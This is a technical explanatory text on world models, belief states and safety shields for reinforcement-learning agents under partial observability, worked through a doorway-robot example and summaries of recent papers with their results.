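These formulas give 0.553 after a first report of motion and 0.214 after a first quiet look, the same values as the doorway model. They don't refer to a person, and an engineer could estimate their constants from the log by comparing how often motion follows different histories. In general, a POMDP with n states has a linear PSR with at most n core tests. At the doorway, the two tests are "motion" and "no motion", whose probabilities sum to 1.

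All three doorway models lead to this same PSR, so the reports can be predicted without choosing between them. Unlike a belief about the person, every number in the PSR is a prediction that can be checked against later observations.

But a PSR has no variable for the person, so a designer can't use one to write a reward for collisions. The value m = 0.214 means a risk of 9%, 16% or 91%, depending on which model is true. Prior knowledge is also harder to use. If the owner learns that twice as many people will arrive next week, only one number in a POMDP's T changes, but all the constants in the PSR change, and working out the new ones requires a model with people in it. Estimated constants may also not describe a possible process. With the formula above, m = 0.05 followed by motion would give a probability of −0.39. In the true process m is always at least 0.17, but in a PSR with poorly estimated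 constants it might fall to 0.05.

### AI in a vat

An engineer who tests an AI agent in a simulation may want to use this equivalence. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how small such a simulation can be without the agent, however intelligent, being able to tell the difference. They use the term "interface" for the probability of each outcome sequence given each action sequence. Observationally equivalent models have the same interface.

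The standard way to shrink a model is bisimulation, which merges states that behave alike. Two states can merge if, for every action, they give the same probabilities of outcomes and of moving to each merged group of states. For example, states that differ only in whether a visitor's coat is red or blue can merge if the colour affects neither the reports nor how visitors come and go. Merging never changes the interface, but it can leave more states than the interface requires.

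Suppose the simulation has a third state, "shift change", from which it continues as if from "present" with probability 0.5 and as if from "absent" otherwise. The next look detects motion with probability 0.66 from "present", 0.17 from "absent" and 0.415 from "shift change". These probabilities all differ, so bisimulation keeps all three states. But the simulator could drop "shift change" and choose "present" or "absent" with equal probability whenever it would have entered that state.

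To detect such redundancy, Rosas and colleagues list the probability of each possible history from each state. The list for "shift change" is the average of the lists for the other two states, so the three lists span only two dimensions. Rosas and colleagues call this number the model's canonical dimension. If it equals the number of states, no smaller model has the same interface. If it is lower, a smaller model with ordinary probabilities may or may not exist, and they know of no general algorithm for building the smallest one.

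If the designer allows negative "probabilities" for the hidden states, a reduction is always possible, and practical algorithms exist for it. The outcomes still have ordinary probabilities, so the agent notices no difference. However, the designer can no longer run the simulation by drawing one state after another, or say which state the world is in. The paper's main trade-off is that the model needing the least memory can be impossible to interpret.

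Among models whose state contains only information from the past, as an agent's memory does, the smallest groups together all histories that lead to the same predictions. It is unique up to renaming, and Rosas and colleagues call it the ε-transducer. Beliefs about any of the equivalent worlds reduce to it by bisimulation. At the doorway, each possible value of m is a separate state of the ε-transducer. Since m falls a little further with every quiet look, the ε-transducer has infinitely many states, although two hidden states are enough to generate the reports. Predicting a process can therefore take much more memory than simulating it.

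Engineers may also want to run a simulation backwards from an accident to find where things went wrong. This requires the probability of the previous state to depend only on the present state and the action between them. The doorway model meets this condition if the robot can only look, but not if it can also knock, because the chance that someone was there one step ago then also depends on whether the robot had knocked just before that.

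These results assume that the simulation must match the interface exactly, and they guarantee only what the agent experiences. A robot behaves the same way in the original and the delayed simulation, but if it crosses after one quiet look, it collides in 9% of cases in the original and 16% in the delayed one. Unless the engineer includes collisions among the outcomes, the smallest simulation may not represent them.

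### What a competent agent must have learned

Some agents learn to act without an explicit model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind must still have learned one, in the sense that its choices reveal the dynamics. The theorem has four premises:

- The agent sees the full state. There are finitely many states and at least two actions, the dynamics don't change over time, and every state can be reached from every other.
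- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal requires certain states or actions now, at the next step or eventually.
- The agent is a policy that takes the history and a goal and returns an action, with no randomness.
- For every goal of up to n steps, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

Anyone who can question such an agent can then estimate each transition probability P = T(s'|s,a) with an error of at most

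√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot watches the glass door and can look or wait. If its first action is "look", it succeeds if the person in the doorway leaves on at most k of the next 100 occasions when it looks at someone there. If its first action is "wait", it succeeds if they leave on more than k. If the true probability of leaving is 0.2, waiting first is better at k = 15, with an 87% chance of success, and looking first is better at k = 25, with a 91% chance. A competent robot therefore switches from "wait" to "look" near k = 20, which reveals the probability without the robot having to state it. The proof needs only n goals of this type.

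For δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound on the error is 0.06 when P is 0.2. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that an agent knows about rare accidents, even if the agent is good at nearly everything. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned any of the dynamics.

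They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth premise, but the recovered model's average error was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. As they point out, the theorem shows that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### When the agent cannot see the state

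The theorem's first premise excludes the solid door. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that premise and also allows policies that act at random. When δ is below one half, an agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities between hidden states, even if every state looks the same to the agent.

This is consistent with the doorway example, where reports could not separate three models, because the goals here refer to the true states. The robot succeeds if the person really leaves more than k times, whether or not the robot can tell. To choose well, it has to know how often people leave, and it can't learn from the reports alone which doorway model is true. Someone must have judged its successes by looking behind the door, or supplied the information in another way. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred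 only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

Goyal and Yadav's 2026 extension, *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, shows that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must contain a predictive model of the observation dynamics, meaning the probability of future observations given the history and the actions. The result assumes that episodes can restart, because an experimenter who wants to query the agent repeatedly after the same history has to regenerate that history each time. Waiting for an exact history to recur takes exponentially more samples than accepting any history that leads to nearly the same belief, and Goyal and Yadav show that this approximation adds only a small, bounded error.

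Observationally equivalent models all have the same observation dynamics. Applied to a perfect doorway robot that only looks, the extraction would return a 21% probability of motion after a quiet look. It could not determine whether the risk of a collision was 9%, 16% or 91%, because the robot would behave the same way in each case.

Even the probabilities of observations take some care to infer from an agent's choices. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives an example of two POMDPs that have different probabilities but always the same best yes-or-no bet. After a quiet look, for instance, a robot should bet on "no motion" whether the probability of motion is 21% or 40%. Offering the robot a lottery with a known chance of winning as the alternative solves this problem. If it prefers to bet on motion when the lottery's chance is 15%, but prefers the lottery at 25%, its estimate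 is between 15% and 25%. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average relative loss of δ̄ compared with perfect choices, the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a loss of 0.1%, the typical error is at most about seven percentage points.

Nayebi also proves that an agent with low average loss can't merge many histories in memory if they require opposite, confident bets. The result covers only distinctions that the agent's tasks test. If no task depends on who is behind the door, the theorem gives no reason to expect that information in the agent's memory.

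### Beliefs inside trained networks

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a network's internal activity. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models. They knew each process exactly, so they could calculate the correct belief after every sequence. They then used linear regression to predict those beliefs from the residual stream, the list of numbers the network passes from one layer to the next.

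One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. The possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the regression recovered that pattern from the 64 numbers in the final layer. The pattern appeared gradually during training. When Shai and colleagues randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences, the regression no longer recovered the pattern.

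A second process made it possible to test whether the network stored more than its next prediction, because some of the process's 36 beliefs imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later symbols. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-symbol predictions. This pattern appeared only in all the layers combined, not in any single layer.

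These networks were tiny, and the processes had only three to five hidden states. The study didn't test whether the networks update their beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses that question by analysing how the attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in a sequence, could build the pattern.

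Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the search to six open language models that had not been trained on such processes. They gave each one sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off. From the last 5,000 letters, linear regression recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 on held-out positions, where 1 is a perfect fit.

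They also changed the activity that the regression had identified. Replacing it with an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, while the appropriate belief left them about as good as before. Unlike the regression alone, this is evidence that the models use the information.

The models' predictions were less impressive than the regression results. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues found that the model's activity often contained enough information for better predictions than the model made. Although they had selected processes that the language models could predict well, the smallest model did no better than a one-letter predictor on several of them.

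In both studies, the experimenters supplied the hidden states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes its general approach as specifying the process, calculating the beliefs and asking whether the network finds them. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, and expect networks to represent beliefs about a minimal one. In the doorway example, even requiring a minimal model doesn't determine what to call the hidden states. If b is the original model's belief that someone is there, the delayed model's belief is 0.1 + 0.7b and the swapped model's is 1 − b. Each of these three beliefs is a linear function of the others, so a regression that recovered one perfectly would recover all three.

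Some researchers therefore define a belief without referring to hidden states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses the term for any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the full history does. By that definition, m is a complete belief at the doorway, although it gives no probability that a person is there.

### From latent states to named ones

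A designer who wants to forbid collisions writes the prohibition in terms of people and doorways. To apply it to a learned model, the designer also needs a link, a function that turns the latent state into probabilities of the named states. If the latent state is m, the original doorway model gives the link

P(present) = (m − 0.17) / 0.49

For the delayed model, the correct link is 0.1 + (m − 0.17) / 0.7, and for the swapped model it is 1 − (m − 0.17) / 0.49. A planner with the wrong link would apply the prohibition correctly and still hit people. The same problem affects a reward R(s,a), because its expected value also depends on these probabilities.

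Identifying the right link takes a modest number of labels rather than more reports. Someone who opens the door 400 times, each time after a single quiet look, should find a person about 36 times if the original model is true, 65 times if the sensor is delayed and 364 times if the states are swapped. A real network's latent state has thousands of numbers instead of one, so its link needs more labels, and they have to cover the situations in which the prohibition applies. If the latent state no longer contains the relevant fact, no link can recover it.

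Updating the model can also break the link between m and the risk. If the owner installs a more accurate sensor and retrains the model, the same value of m will correspond to a different risk. The rule against collisions stays the same, but somebody has to open the door again to find out which risk each value of m now corresponds to.

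## Forbidden outcomes when the model is given

Suppose the robot's model is complete, with a named state for a person in the doorway and correct values for T and Z. The owner can then write a rule against collisions in terms of the model. Let F be the set of forbidden states. At the doorway, F contains only "collision", which the robot enters if it crosses while someone is there.

### Four ways to write the rule

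| Rule | Formula | Effect at the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty K | Maximise E[Σ γᵗ(R(sₜ,aₜ) − K·1{sₜ₊₁ ∈ F})] | 9.7% of runs end in a collision with K = 20, 4.3% with K = 100 |
| Budget d on expected cost | Maximise E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗC(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ d | Limits the average number of collisions per run |
| Risk limit δ | P(sₜ ∈ F for some t) ≤ δ | At 5%, two quiet looks are enough; at 2%, the robot never crosses |
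| Certainty | P(sₜ ∈ F for some t) = 0 | The robot never crosses |

Penalizing forbidden outcomes in the reward leaves the problem an ordinary POMDP, while setting a budget for them makes it a constrained POMDP, which has a cost function C alongside the reward.

If a collision counts as 1 and there is no discounting, a budget at the doorway is the same as a risk limit, because a run can contain only one collision. The two rules differ when collisions can repeat. A budget of 0.05 collisions a day allows one collision on 5% of days, or ten collisions on 0.5% of days. The chance of at least one collision is never greater than the expected number, so this budget also keeps the daily risk within 5%. A discounted budget does not guarantee this limit. With γ = 0.9, a collision at step 20 counts as only 0.12, so a robot could have a 41% chance of causing one and still stay within a budget of 0.05.

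The last two rows of the table assume that the limit applies to each crossing, given everything the robot has observed. One quiet look leaves a risk of 9.1% and two leave 4.2%, so a 5% limit requires two. After a report of motion, the robot almost always needs three quiet looks in a row. It can never meet a 2% limit, because new arrivals keep its belief above 2.96%. It can never be certain that no one is there either, because the sensor may have missed someone. If the rule is a 2% limit or certainty, the robot can only keep looking.

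A limit on the average over all runs is weaker. A robot can stay within an average risk of 5% by following the policy for a penalty of 20 on one run in eight, chosen at random, and the policy for 100 on the others. If it can also leave without crossing, it can meet an average limit of 2% by giving up immediately on just over half its runs and taking a 4.3% risk on the rest, but this doesn't make the runs it completes any safer for the people it meets.

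### Why a penalty does not fix the risk

Let p be the probability that a run ends in a collision, N the average number of looks and c the price of each look. If every run ends in a crossing, the expected total reward is:

10(1 − p) − Kp − cN = 10 − (10 + K)p − cN

The best policy therefore depends on the penalty only through the ratio (10 + K)/c. With K = 100 and c = 1, this ratio is 110 and the robot collides in 4.3% of runs. If the owner becomes less patient and raises c to 3.67, the ratio falls to 30, the same as for K = 20 and c = 1, and the robot collides in 9.7% of runs, even though the penalty is still 100. The penalty would have to rise to about 393 to restore the old risk. A busier corridor or a worse sensor would also change the risk.

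A designer can solve the problem repeatedly with different penalties until the risk is right. But the best policy changes in jumps as the penalty grows, so there may be no penalty that gives a risk of exactly 5%. Many reinforcement learning methods adjust the penalty automatically during training. An agent trained this way may break the limit many times before the penalty is high enough.

### Risk per action and risk per lifetime

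A robot with a 4.3% risk of collision at each doorway has a 58% chance of at least one collision in 20 independent crossings. To keep that chance below 5%, the risk per crossing would have to be below about 0.26%, which the robot cannot achieve with this sensor.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a general version of this relationship for agents that see the state. Their rule allows an action only if the agent could then keep its risk of entering F within a fixed number of steps at or below δ by behaving as safely as possible. An agent that starts safely, follows this rule for n steps and always has an allowed action enters F with probability at most

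1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

With δ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is 96%. Looking further ahead when judging each action does not improve it, because the rule requires only that a safe continuation exist. The agent may choose a different action at the next step and take on up to δ of new risk. Earlier methods compared each action with the safest one available, which gives no overall guarantee, because even the safest action may be very dangerous. The stricter rule can leave the agent with no allowed action.

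To enforce a limit on the whole lifetime, a system has to keep track of how much risk remains. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add this number, q, to the state. It starts at the lifetime limit. They first compute β(s), a close upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching F from state s. With each action, the agent then assigns a new allowance q'(s') to every possible next state, under two conditions:

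Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) q'(s') ≤ q and q'(s') ≥ β(s')

Suppose the limit is 5% and an action has a 2% chance of causing a collision. Since β is 1 for a collision, that outcome uses 0.02 of the allowance, which leaves at most (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98, or 3.1%, if there is no collision. A second such action leaves at most 1.1%, which is less than the 2% risk of a third, so a third is not allowed. The agent can also give a larger allowance to states where taking risks brings more reward.

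Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy of this kind that depends only on the enlarged state stays within the lifetime limit, even during training. The best such policy also earns close to the highest reward possible under the limit. But the proof requires finitely many states that the agent can see, and known dynamics for everything relevant to safety. At the solid door, beliefs would have to serve as the states, and there are infinitely many beliefs.

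### Shields that track the possible states

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any that would break the rule. The guarantee comes from the shield, so the agent can be a neural network that nobody understands.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), built shields that aim for certainty in a POMDP. They need to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how probable they are. The method has four steps:

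1. The system keeps a set B of all the states the world could be in. After action a and observation o, the new set contains each state s' that can follow from some state in B and can produce o.
2. Before the agent starts, a solver finds the "winning" sets, those from which some policy avoids F with certainty. If the task has a goal, the policy must also reach it with probability 1.
3. The shield allows an action only if every observation that could follow leads to another winning set.
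4. The agent chooses freely among the allowed actions.

The shield has to look ahead because an action can make a later accident unavoidable. Without brakes, the coasting robot from the section on dynamics needs two metres to stop from one metre per second, so the shield must prevent it from reaching that speed within two metres of a closed door.

When a forbidden outcome must be avoided with certainty, the exact probabilities don't matter, because any state with a probability above zero counts as possible. At the doorway, B contains both "present" and "absent" after every look, so the shield always blocks crossing. If the sensor never missed anyone, a look that raised no alarm would remove "present" from B and the shield would allow the robot to cross, however many false alarms the sensor gave at other times.

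A model that includes impossible transitions still gives a valid shield for avoiding F, though the shield may block more than it needs to. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the transitions must match the real ones exactly, because the model's only path to the goal might not really exist. A missing transition is more dangerous. Suppose the sensor never misses anyone, but the modeller leaves out the transition for a person arriving. After a single reading that detects no one, the shield would allow the robot to cross at any later time, even if the sensor had stopped working.

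Carr and colleagues tested their shields with several deep learning methods in six small grid worlds with hidden hazards. They averaged the number of episodes with a violation across the six worlds, for one learning method over 5,000 episodes:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
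| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield also helped the agents learn. In one world, an unshielded agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47, so it found the reward much more often. But a shield doesn't guide the agent towards the goal. In a world where the agent had to escape from a pursuer, random actions reached the exit only about 8% of the time with a shield, compared with about 1% without one.

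### Splitting a shield into parts

Deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially. The main difficulty is that n states can form 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces this number by dividing the world into regions, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computing a shield for each. Each regional model also includes the states just outside its border, so that its shield can block exits that lead straight into F. While the agent acts, the system tracks the possible states in every region and permits only actions that every regional shield allows. If every state belongs to at least one region and the starting states match, the combined shield keeps the agent out of F.

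The table shows, for each kind of world, the largest version for which the solver could compute an undivided shield within 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours), and the next larger version.

| World | States | Undivided shield | Divided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | Ran out of time | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
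| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Ran out of time | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evade, 10 × 10 | 16,391 | Ran out of time | 1,609 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Ran out of time | 4,601 s |

The paper claims that the method handles worlds two orders of magnitude larger than before, but in this table they are between 1.6 and 5 times as large. The method also produced a shield for a 16 × 16 version of Evade, whose full size could not be determined.

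Agents with divided shields had no violations. They succeeded in 75% of runs during learning, compared with 90% for agents with an undivided shield and 25% for agents with none. After learning, agents with either kind of shield succeeded in 95% of runs, and agents without one in 40%. People chose the regions by hand, and the paper leaves choosing them automatically to future work.

A divided shield still requires certainty, so it would block crossing at the doorway just as an undivided one does. Most sensors can miss things, so a useful shield often has to account for probabilities.

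### When the error rates come from a limited test

The doorway sensor's miss rate of 20% must have come from a test. If an engineer put someone behind the door 100 times and the sensor missed them 20 times, the true rate could still be higher than 20%. Scarbro and Mangal developed a shield for cases where the dynamics are known exactly but the perception errors are estimated from a limited number of labelled examples.

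For each state s and perception output o, they replace Z(o|s) with an interval. If perception gave output o in k of n tests in state s, the ends of the interval are:

Z⁻ = BetaInv(α/2; k, n − k + 1)

Z⁺ = BetaInv(1 − α/2; k + 1, n − k)

BetaInv is a quantile of the beta distribution, and α is the accepted chance that the interval does not contain the true rate. The upper end is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer such outputs is α/2. For 20 misses in 100 tests and α = 0.05, the interval runs from 12.7% to 29.2%. A POMDP with intervals in place of Z is called an interval POMDP.

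The robot now has a range of beliefs, one for each possible Z. If the sensor's false-alarm rate is known to be 10%, the robot's belief after two quiet looks lies between 2.3% and 7.0%, instead of at 4.2%. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable under every belief in this range. With a 5% limit, the robot needs four quiet looks instead of two. If the engineer ran 1,000 tests and the sensor missed 200 people, the highest risk after two quiet looks would be 4.9%, and two would be enough again.

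If the false-alarm rate is estimated from 10 false alarms in 100 tests, the true rate could be as high as 17.6%, which would make a quiet look weaker evidence that the doorway is empty. The highest possible risk then levels off at about 5.3%, so the robot never crosses.

In general, the shield works as follows:

1. Ignoring perception, the designer chooses a safe set C and lists the acceptable actions in each state. These are the actions that keep the system in C with probability at least g.
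2. At each step, the shield applies the dynamics and the new observation to every belief in its current set, using every Z within the intervals.
3. The exact result quickly becomes too complicated to store, so the shield keeps only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. It finds these by linear programming, and the bounds always include all the beliefs in the exact set.
4. For a proposed action, the shield finds the belief within the bounds that gives the lowest probability of being in a state where the action is acceptable. It allows the action if that probability is at least β.

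The method lets Z change from step to step within the intervals, which makes it more cautious than necessary if the error rates are fixed. For example, if the sensor reports motion on the first look and none on the second, the doorway shield calculates the risk using a detection rate of 87% for the first look and 71% for the second. These rates give the highest risk, but a sensor with a fixed detection rate could not have both.

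Scarbro and Mangal prove that if the agent starts in C and takes only allowed actions, then for any number of steps H:

P_data[ P(the system stays in C up to step H) ≥ (βg)ᴴ ] ≥ 1 − α

The outer probability refers to the test data, since an unlucky set of tests can produce intervals that miss the true rates. Here α limits the total chance of this across all entries of Z. One example has 16 states and 16 outputs, so a total of 5% leaves about 0.02% for each of the 256 intervals, which makes them much wider.

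The inner bound falls quickly with time. With β = 0.95 and g = 1, it guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. In a simulation with these values, the agent avoided failure in 66% of runs, even though the shield required every action to have at least a 95% probability of being acceptable.

### Four case studies

The simulations covered four problems:

- In TaxiNet, an aircraft follows the centre line of a runway using a camera. The model has 16 states and 16 observations, with error rates from a trained network.
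- Obstacle is a grid with 50 states but only three observations.
- CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, has 82 states and 82 observations.
- Refuel has 344 states and 29 observations. The agent can't directly observe whether it has crashed or run out of fuel.

A trained neural network proposed the actions, and if the shield blocked one, the system chose an allowed action at random. If no action was allowed, the run counted as stuck. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck. The percentages are out of 200 runs with error rates chosen at random within the intervals. For each adjustable shield, the table gives results for the value of β with the fewest failures.

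| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on all beliefs | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | Too slow | Too slow |
| Random sample of beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Single belief from measured rates | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Set of possible states | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | Too many sets |
| Latest observation only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |

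The shield that tracks possible states has the doorway problem on TaxiNet, where no set of states is winning, so the shield blocks almost every action. When the observations nearly identify the state, as in CartPole, the choice of shield hardly matters.

The shield with bounds on all beliefs failed less often than the single-belief shield on TaxiNet and Obstacle, but it got stuck more often. When Scarbro and Mangal instead chose β to maximise the number of runs completed safely, the single-belief shield completed 63% on TaxiNet and 42% on Obstacle, compared with 53% and 31% for the shield with bounds on all beliefs. On Refuel, the shield that used only the latest observation completed 97% of runs and failed in the other 3%.

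The advantage in safety is also uncertain. On TaxiNet, raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 should have made the bounded shield safer, but failures rose from 25.5% to 34%. Another test there used error rates chosen to cause as many failures as possible. At β = 0.9, with the best interval width for each shield, the bounded shield failed in 27% of runs and the single-belief shield in 29.5%, but the bounded shield got stuck in 19.5% of runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5%. Some of the extra blocking comes from loose bounds. The lowest probability within the bounds was on average about 0.05 below the lowest found by random sampling, which is as large as the whole margin when β is 0.95.

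Computing time limits the method to small models. On TaxiNet, each decision took 83 milliseconds with bounds on all beliefs and 9 microseconds with a single belief. The bounded shield was impractical for CartPole, which has 82 states. Sampling beliefs is faster and worked on all four problems, but it gives no guarantee because it can miss the most dangerous belief.

### Conformal shields

Scarbro and colleagues instead use the sets of possible states described in the section on perception. Their shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set, which requires neither Z nor a belief.

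They make three criticisms of POMDP shields. First, the designer has to model how states produce observations, which is impractical for camera images. Second, the agent has to compute beliefs, which many real systems don't do. Third, the existing shields required certainty of staying safe for an unlimited time, but an aircraft that taxis forever will often have probability 1 of eventually leaving the runway. The interval shield avoids most of these problems. It treats the perception model's output as the observation, so the designer doesn't have to model images, and it gives a guarantee for a limited number of steps. It still needs a set of beliefs, but the shield can track these without any change to the agent.

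A conformal shield does not use the history, so no setting makes the robot at the doorway wait for a second quiet look. Suppose someone was present in a third of the calibration examples. If the prediction set contains only "absent" after a quiet look and both states after motion, it leaves out the true state only when the sensor misses someone, which happens 6.7% of the time. That meets a 90% requirement, so the robot can cross after one quiet look, at a risk of 9.1%. To meet a 95% requirement, the set must also include "present" after a quiet look, and then the robot can never cross.

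Scarbro and Mangal compared the conformal shield with the single-belief shield on a version of TaxiNet with simulated images. The single-belief shield completed 38% of runs safely, while the conformal shield completed at most 25%. At its most cautious setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At its most permissive setting, it never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs.

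The conformal shield also has a weaker guarantee. The bound 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ applies only when perception is perfect. For imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues leave even a per-action guarantee to future work, because the shield changes which states the agent visits, so the calibration data may no longer match them.

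## Forbidden outcomes in learned models

When a robot arm picks up an open bag of sweets, anyone watching can tell whether the sweets have spilled. But it is hard to write the forbidden set F as a formula over positions and speeds, or to simulate how a soft bag bends and its contents slide out. The shields in the previous section need named states and known transitions, so an engineer can't use them here. But the engineer can record the arm handling many bags and mark the images that show sweets on the table.

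*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses such recordings to build a latent safety filter. Like a shield, the filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, but it uses a learned world model to do so.

### How a latent safety filter works

1. Engineers train a world model on recorded actions and observations, including some failures. The model provides the latent state z and a prediction of the next one, z'.
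2. People label images as safe or failed. A classifier ℓ(z) learns to give positive numbers to safe latent states and negative numbers to failures.
3. Reinforcement learning inside the world model estimates V(z), which measures how far from failure the robot can stay if it does its best from now on. It also produces a fallback policy that tries to stay that far away.
4. When the task policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state. If V of that state is above a threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

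The classifier's training loss is the average of max(0, m − ℓ(z)) over safe images plus the average of max(0, m + ℓ(z)) over failures. The positive margin m prevents the classifier from reaching zero loss by outputting 0 for every input.

The third step solves a safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z')] }

An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so later gains can make up for a bad moment. The minimum here keeps only the worst moment. If the forbidden area for the coasting robot from the section on dynamics begins at a line on the floor, ℓ is the distance d to that line, which becomes negative once the robot is over it. From speed v the robot coasts 2v metres, so V = d − 2v. When the robot is 1.5 metres from the line and moving towards it at one metre per second, ℓ is 1.5 and the robot is still in a permitted place. But V is −0.5, because the robot will overshoot the line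 by half a metre even if it switches off its motors immediately.

No such formula exists for a latent state with hundreds of dimensions, so the filter has to approximate V. Nakamura and colleagues add a discount factor to ensure that the equation has a single solution:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z')] }

Discounting makes distant failures look less serious. If ℓ is 1 for every safe state and −1 for every failure, a state from which the robot will inevitably fail in k steps has V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.95, this is negative only up to k = 13. A filter with a threshold of zero would therefore let the robot enter a state from which it is certain to fail 14 steps later. With a threshold of 0.3, the value used in the experiments on a real arm, the filter would reject such states up to 20 steps before failure.

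The expected value in the equation is also not a risk limit. An action that leads to V = −1 with probability 0.1 and to V = 1 otherwise averages 0.8, so the filter allows it. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a designer could use the worst of several sampled futures instead of the average.

### Toy cars, blocks and sweets

The first test used a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The filter learned from images and the car's heading, and its fallback policy kept the car safe for 240 of 250 difficult starting positions, compared with 246 for a filter that learned from the true state. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified a crash as unavoidable from positions where only a right turn could prevent it. This error is cautious, but a gap in the data can also make the filter miss a danger.

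In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier gave a negative value only at step 28, when they had fallen. The table compares the filter with one that blocks actions whose estimated risk of failure is above a limit. Each row covers 50 runs.

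| Filter | Lifted safely | Knocked over a red block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The final test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were successful lifts and 150 were spills. The task policy learned from people lifting a bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed, so its training data contained no spills. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out. The filter did not interfere with a second policy that already lifted the bag well.

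The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar, but the learned dynamics did not match how they move.

The filter also needs a new V for every new forbidden outcome. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply an image of the outcome to avoid, such as objects swept into one part of a table. Training treats any recorded image as a possible forbidden outcome, and V measures how similar the robot's situation could become to that image. Conformal calibration sets a similarity threshold that catches a chosen share of the image pairs people consider similar. The filter then applies that threshold to V, but the calibration does not cover errors in V itself.

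### When the latent state omits the danger

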